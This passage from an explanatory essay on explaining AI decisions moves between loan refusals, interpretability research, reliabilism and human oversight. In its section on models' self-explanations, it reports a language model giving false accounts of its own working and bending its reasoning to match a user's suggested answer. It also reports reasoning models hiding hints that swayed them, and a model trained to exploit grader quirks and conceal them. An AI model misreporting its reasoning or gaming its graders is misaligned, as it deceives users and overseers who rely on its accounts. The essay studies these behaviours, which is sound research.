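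Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions, though by different amounts. With so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice, or how well the concepts would carry over to a real game.

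The result still weakens the claim that people cannot acquire concepts that a network has learned, but it is less helpful as a model for explaining decisions. The grandmasters saw examples of good moves rather than a definition, so they may have gained a skill without being able to state the idea behind it. They also had a lifetime of chess experience to build on. The refused loan applicant needs an explanation she can read in a letter and use to argue with the lender.

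### What language models write about their own answers

Asking a language model to explain its answer would be far easier than tracing its computation. Language models readily produce such explanations, and a lender that used one could attach the model's explanation to every loan refusal. The graphs let researchers compare some of these explanations with the computation that produced the answer.

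Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It does not work through the columns from right to left. One path estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92, while another works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. The two together give 95. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. (The pattern is not perfect, since suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92.)

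When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. According to the team, a language model learns to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and it learns to explain by imitating texts in which people describe how they do sums. The Dutch regulator's warning about asking a model to account for itself fits this case closely.

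A model's wrong account of how it adds harms nobody, but its stated reasons can also be wrong when they matter. In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, by 5. The user had suggested 4 as the final answer. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine and a step towards the answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new one. If a loan officer typed "this one looks like a refusal to me", a model might likewise fit its reasons to his opinion.

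The model's written working is sometimes accurate. When it had to find a square root that it could calculate, the graph matched the steps it wrote, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change its final answer. Someone reading only the two texts could hardly tell the real calculation from the invented one.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often this kind of omission happens in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers did not look inside the models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor had chosen a particular option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.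 If a lending model left out a decisive factor this often, most of its refusal letters would not give the applicant the real reason.

Training can also teach a model not to disclose its habits. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known quirks in the programs that grade language models, and to avoid mentioning them. One quirk was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Features for these quirks were active in all 100 ordinary conversations that the team tried. Suppressing these features reduced the chance of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The team found evidence in the model's internal features of a habit that it did not disclose in its answers, but they knew what to look for because colleagues had planted it.

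### Which contents a model could put into words

More recently, researchers have studied which parts of a model's activity the model could report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here show how much a slight change in each internal number would change each output. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that the model's current activity is ready to express in words.

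The team calls this set of representations the J-space. Anthropic, where the team works, says the model can use the contents of the J-space for many tasks. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and conversed normally but lost the more demanding abilities, such as silently working through intermediate steps.

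The same finding limits what a model could report about its own processing. Most of that processing, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, happens outside the J-space. If a lending model automatically inferred an applicant's district from the spelling of her street name in this way, it might have no internal content about the district to put into words. Even when the content is available, the model might not report it truthfully. An auditor could instead use the lens to read the content directly and compare it with the model's written reasons, which would be a better check than asking the model again.

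These are early results from the company that built the model. Outsiders have begun to repeat parts of the work, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model whose weights anyone can download. Finding "France" with the lens does not establish how reliable it is when a decision depends on hundreds of weak influences, as a credit score may.

### Two views of where this is going

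Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for much more of this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for something like a medical scan for AI models, and set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. His main concern is the safety of powerful systems, but he also mentions mortgage decisions as an area where the law requires explanations and opacity prevents companies from using AI.

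In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of research in the field have had little practical return. They think a system complex enough to do what modern AI does is unlikely to reduce to mechanisms a person could grasp, just as a meteorologist could not forecast the weather by following each molecule. They would prefer to find broad patterns of activity that go with properties such as honesty, and learn to monitor and control those patterns.

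DeepMind's experiment supports part of their case, because a linear probe, which looks for one broad pattern and ignores the mechanism, beat the method that tried to list the model's individual concepts. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their own graphs could easily miss the one computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

The clock-arithmetic network shows that some mechanisms can be reduced to a page of trigonometry, and within about two years of that work researchers had partial accounts of a commercial language model. The two camps are closer in practice than the titles of their papers suggest, since the Jacobian lens is used to find contents that affect the output and does not require a full wiring diagram. Amodei's goal is much harder to defend on the evidence so far. Meeting it would mean going from success on a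 quarter of chosen prompts to reliable success on most problems by 2027. That would take a large improvement in the methods, and their standard tests can barely distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one.

### From laboratory examples to a refused applicant

None of these studies explained a decision made about a real person. The closest example is the pregnant patient, an invented textbook case with a fairly obvious diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say that nobody should trust a model's medical answers because of it.

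A bank could try these methods on its own network. But to explain a single refusal, it would have to train an autoencoder or a stand-in model, name the features that mattered, and test them on the original network, and it might still not have a satisfying explanation. Running the network again with a debt of 13,300 euros would take a moment and give the applicant information she could use.

These methods are more useful when someone already knows that a network treats a group badly and wants to know how. The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example could see that its algorithm was rejecting black applicants, but it could not find the cause. Its engineers could train a linear probe on data from customers who had agreed to state their race, to test whether the network's internal numbers reveal it. The probe could show only that the information was there, not that the network used it. To test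 that, the engineers would have to remove the pattern that encodes race from real applicants' numbers, run the rest of the network and see whether the decisions changed. If they did, the engineers could look for the transactions or addresses that produced the pattern, and would have some idea of what to repair.

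## Relying on a system no one can explain

If engineers at the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example never found the cause of the racial gap, the bank would still have to decide whether to keep using its network. A hospital faces a similar choice if its network reads scans well but nobody can explain how. Some philosophers think a good enough track record can justify using such systems without an explanation.

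### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, examine an influential argument from 2019 in which the philosopher Alex John London compares opaque networks with drugs like these. In outline:

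1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody fully understands if careful trials have shown that it works.
2. An opaque network resembles such a treatment. It relies on associations in data, no theory guides it, and nobody can say how it reaches its results.
3. Trials can show how well a network does a particular task, as they can for a drug.
4. So doctors may use an opaque network for tasks at which trials have shown that it works better than the alternatives.

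London adds that doctors have harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Similarly, if a hospital chose a less accurate model because its staff could understand it, some patients might go undiagnosed.

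There is good evidence for the third step in at least one case. In a trial that Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, 80,033 women had their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in both groups and significantly less work for staff in the AI group. A hospital can learn much of what it needs to know from these results, although the trial tested the program only in combination with a person.

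Many systems lack such evidence. Paragon Health Institute, an American policy institute, cites a 2025 study in which AI medical devices that lacked validation were more likely to be recalled.

London also responds to the asthma case by arguing that the network's predictions were correct under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use them to decide who could go home. That is true, but Caruana's team noticed the danger from a readable rule. A trial that let the network decide who went home could also have exposed the danger, but only after patients with asthma had been harmed.

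### Reliability without transparency

Computational reliabilism is a more general version of this position. It holds that people can be justified in believing a computer's output because a reliable process produced it, even if they can't follow the process. Durán and Formanek developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

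Their example is a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor may believe that a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A run of good results could be luck, so Durán and Jongsma look for four signs of reliability:

- developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they have checked that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model;
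- the program and the methods behind it have a record of successes and failures that people can examine;
- experts in the field have judged it sound.

High accuracy alone does not justify relying on a system. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. It was right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing its classifications even so, because facial features alone are no reason to think that someone is a criminal.

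This answers the worry that reliabilists would have to accept any program with good figures. But Durán can reject the face network only because he knows what kind of data it uses. An expert asked to approve a network that reads 3,000 transactions can't easily tell whether it relies on missed rent or on grocery shopping on Thursdays. Her judgement is one of the four signs of reliability, and she needs some understanding of the network to make it.

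Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation programs would help her, because they may be as opaque as the network they explain. This objection is fair for a heatmap that a doctor has to take on trust, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which is easy to check, or to a model that people can read directly. The two philosophers do accept that transparency can contribute to reliability, alongside other evidence.

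### Changed conditions and rare cases

In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its flight. Part of its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software allowed.

Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, uses the Ariane accident to illustrate Humphreys's objection that a single error can be serious enough to undo a claim to reliability, even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the signs of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. That fits Ariane, since nobody had properly checked the old software against the new flight path. But a missing check is much easier to identify after an accident than before one.

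With a neural network, it may be hard even to know which changes to watch for. Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a network that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as a cough and a lost sense of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms become less common and the network gets worse. A hospital using the network could anticipate the decline if it knew which symptoms the network relied on. This is a serious weakness in the argument from reliability, because predicting where a network will fail takes some knowledge of how it works, as well as past test results.

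Ratti and Zuchowski suggest borrowing another practice from medicine besides the clinical trial. A drug is useful only with information about the dose, the timing and the patients it suits. The makers of a network could likewise report what data it learned from, who should use it, for what purpose, and how they measured its performance. A hospital could then judge whether its own patients were similar enough to those in the data. Hospitals need this information because a program may work better in some places than others. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a cancer program, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

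A lender can also monitor its network's mistakes, but it learns about them slowly. Nubank's model predicts whether customers will miss payments six months later. If a recession made such a model unreliable, the bank could make bad decisions for six months before repayment records showed the problem.

Another problem is that a network can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on a rare group. If it is right for only half the patients in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the total, and for 98.5 per cent of everyone else, it is still right 98 per cent of the time overall. Testing the group separately helps only if the group is large enough. A condition that affects one woman in 10,000 would occur in about four of the roughly 40,000 women in the AI half of the mammography trial. Even if the staff and the program read all four scans correctly, they might be right about such scans only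 half the time, because they would then still have a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. Doctors also see few rare cases, but they can sometimes reason about them from what they know of the disease.

### When being right on average is no answer

Suppose a lender can prove that 95 of every 100 people its network refuses would have defaulted. That gives the lender a reason to use the network, but the lender could send the same figure to all 100 people, including the five it wrongly refused. An applicant whose file lists a debt of 30,000 euros when she owes 10,000 could not discover the error from the 95 percent figure.

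A patient is in a better position than a loan applicant, because she and the hospital both want the correct diagnosis, and doctors can check it with a biopsy. The lender wants to avoid defaults, and an applicant it refuses may gain nothing when it succeeds. The applicant also can't avoid being scored without giving up on the loan, whereas a patient can decline a drug. An argument from medicine is therefore weaker when an institution uses it to justify decisions that people have reason to contest.

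Durán and Jongsma themselves conclude that a reliable result is necessary but not sufficient for acting. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two cautious doctors could both believe the prediction, yet one might give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms. They stress that believing a result does not by itself justify acting on it.

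### Testing a network from outside

The reliability argument depends on the system being reliable, which people can test without looking inside it. The results are sometimes unimpressive. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six tools that estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Most tools of this kind are simple statistical models, so the low scores reflect how hard the behaviour is to predict, not the opacity of neural networks. A court could not defend an opaque tool on the strength of a record like this alone.

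Lenders find it harder to check their refusals, because someone who never gets a loan can't show that she would have repaid it. A bank could approve a random sample of the people its network would refuse. If 50 such people got loans and 20 repaid, the bank could estimate that about 40 per cent of its refusals were mistaken, though it wouldn't know which ones.

In the mortgage case, an auditor would first want to compare the bank's errors for black and white applicants. The bank doesn't record race, so the auditor would have to ask applicants or estimate it. Suppose the results for two groups of 1,000 people look like this:

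| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (90 per cent would repay) | 800 | 500 |
| Refused (50 per cent would repay) | 200 | 500 |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
| Share of all good payers whom the bank refused | 12 per cent | 36 per cent |

An approval predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and a refusal predicts default equally well. Yet a good payer in group B is about three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The bank would cite the first fact, and a rejected applicant would cite the second. When groups repay at different rates, a bank usually can't make both measures equal unless it predicts perfectly. The test reveals the gap, but people still have to decide which measure should be equal.

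The auditor could then change one fact at a time. The files don't list race, so he can't change that, but he can change an applicant's address. If applicants from poor districts often get approved once their files show a different address, the network is using address or something the auditor changed along with it.

If changing one detail in a person's file doesn't change her score, the network may still be using a proxy for race. Suppose it takes three points off the score of anyone who lives or shops in a poor district. If she does both, changing only her address or only where she shops leaves the penalty in place. The auditor has to change both together to detect the penalty, and a file with 3,000 transactions contains about 4.5 million pairs.

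The bank could learn from these tests that its network wrongly refuses more black applicants and that address is part of the reason. The tests would not show how the network came to use address. To find out whether a network retrained without address would rely on another proxy, the bank would have to retrain the network and repeat the tests.

### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

Many laws rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment that tested this safeguard with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

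The team first asked 528 members of the public to do sums and to play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. It then trained models to predict how well people did at these tasks. In summer 2023 each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had worked well or paid back more. About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third were advised by a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest were advised by a "fair" AI that was given neither.

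The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory, generic AI as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals also saw how much each fact about an applicant had contributed to its advice. Their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

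It isn't clear that the overseers simply deferred to the AI. In an early account, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored its advice. In a later one, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often, and concluded that oversight alone is not enough. Both accounts count against human oversight as a safeguard, because it works only if people reject bad advice more often than good advice. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who received AI advice also received explanations. It was also a game with small sums, so the results may not apply to real loans.

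*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, but it also notes recent research in real institutions suggesting that oversight can work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw a defendant's risk score anchored on it, and in some conditions this widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

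Judges seem less easily influenced. The same work describes a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned towards their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. There is little evidence about when those overrides improve or worsen decisions.

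*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Even so, a reviewer with the power to reject outputs may fail to spot a bad one, so she needs something to check them against. For example, a loan officer might phone an applicant and learn that her income fell because she was on maternity leave, information the network may not have had. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

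A lender could also test its reviewers by secretly adding files that the system is known to have gotten wrong to their ordinary work. If a reviewer caught only 20 of 100 such files, the lender would know not to count on her to catch the system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases like these and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers.

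### Deciding again, paying or doing without

An appeal protects an applicant better if an officer decides her case afresh without seeing the network's score, so that the score cannot influence him. He would apply published criteria to her income, her debts and any new documents, and give reasons that she could challenge. She would have an explanation of the final decision, even if nobody could explain the network's original one.

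This has drawbacks. The officer may predict repayment less well than the network and may have prejudices of his own. Appeals also don't help people who don't know that they can appeal or who doubt that it is worth the trouble. The lender could reduce this last problem by reopening a random sample of refusals itself. If officers reversed many of them, the lender would also learn that something was wrong with either the network or the officers.

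Victims can be compensated without an explanation of the network, but someone has to identify them. Identifying them can be fairly easy in medicine. If a network misses a tumour that a later scan reveals, the hospital could pay the patient without making her prove what went wrong inside the network. Most people who were wrongly refused a loan can't be identified, because they never had the chance to show they would repay it. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses, such as months in prison or a cancer that doctors could have treated earlier.

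The remaining option is not to use the network. The case for this is strongest when nobody can observe whether the decisions were right, the harm is hard to undo, and the person needs to contest the grounds. A network that denied prisoners parole would meet all three conditions, including the first, because nobody could find out whether someone it kept in prison would have committed a crime if released. The case is weakest for uses like reading the patient's scan. If using a network reduced missed tumours from 20 to 10 in every 1,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that rejected it because no one could explain it would miss ten more tumours for every 1,000 of these patients.

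### What an explanation costs

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that explanations are useful to society only when their total benefits exceed their costs. They would first consider who needs the explanation and how much harm the system could do, then review the available technical methods, and finally choose how much to explain. The costs include creating and storing records of each decision, lost accuracy, and applicants gaming the system.

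Suppose a lender spends 5 euros explaining each of 10,000 loan refusals, or 50,000 euros in all. If 40 people find mistakes as a result, and each correction is worth 1,000 euros to them, the benefits total 40,000 euros and the explanations fail a cost-benefit test.

But the costs are much easier to count than the benefits. The Finnish applicant's explanation revealed a practice that could have affected many other people, and having to explain its rules may stop a lender from adopting a bad one. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The 40 people with mistakes in their files would be worse off so that the lender could save money. Vredenburgh's test is whether the lender could reasonably reject the burden of explaining, and at 5 euros a refusal it would be difficult to argue that it could.

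The argument is more useful for choosing between kinds of explanation. A lender can produce a counterfactual with almost no effort, while tracing how a hospital's network read a single scan might take a specialist days.
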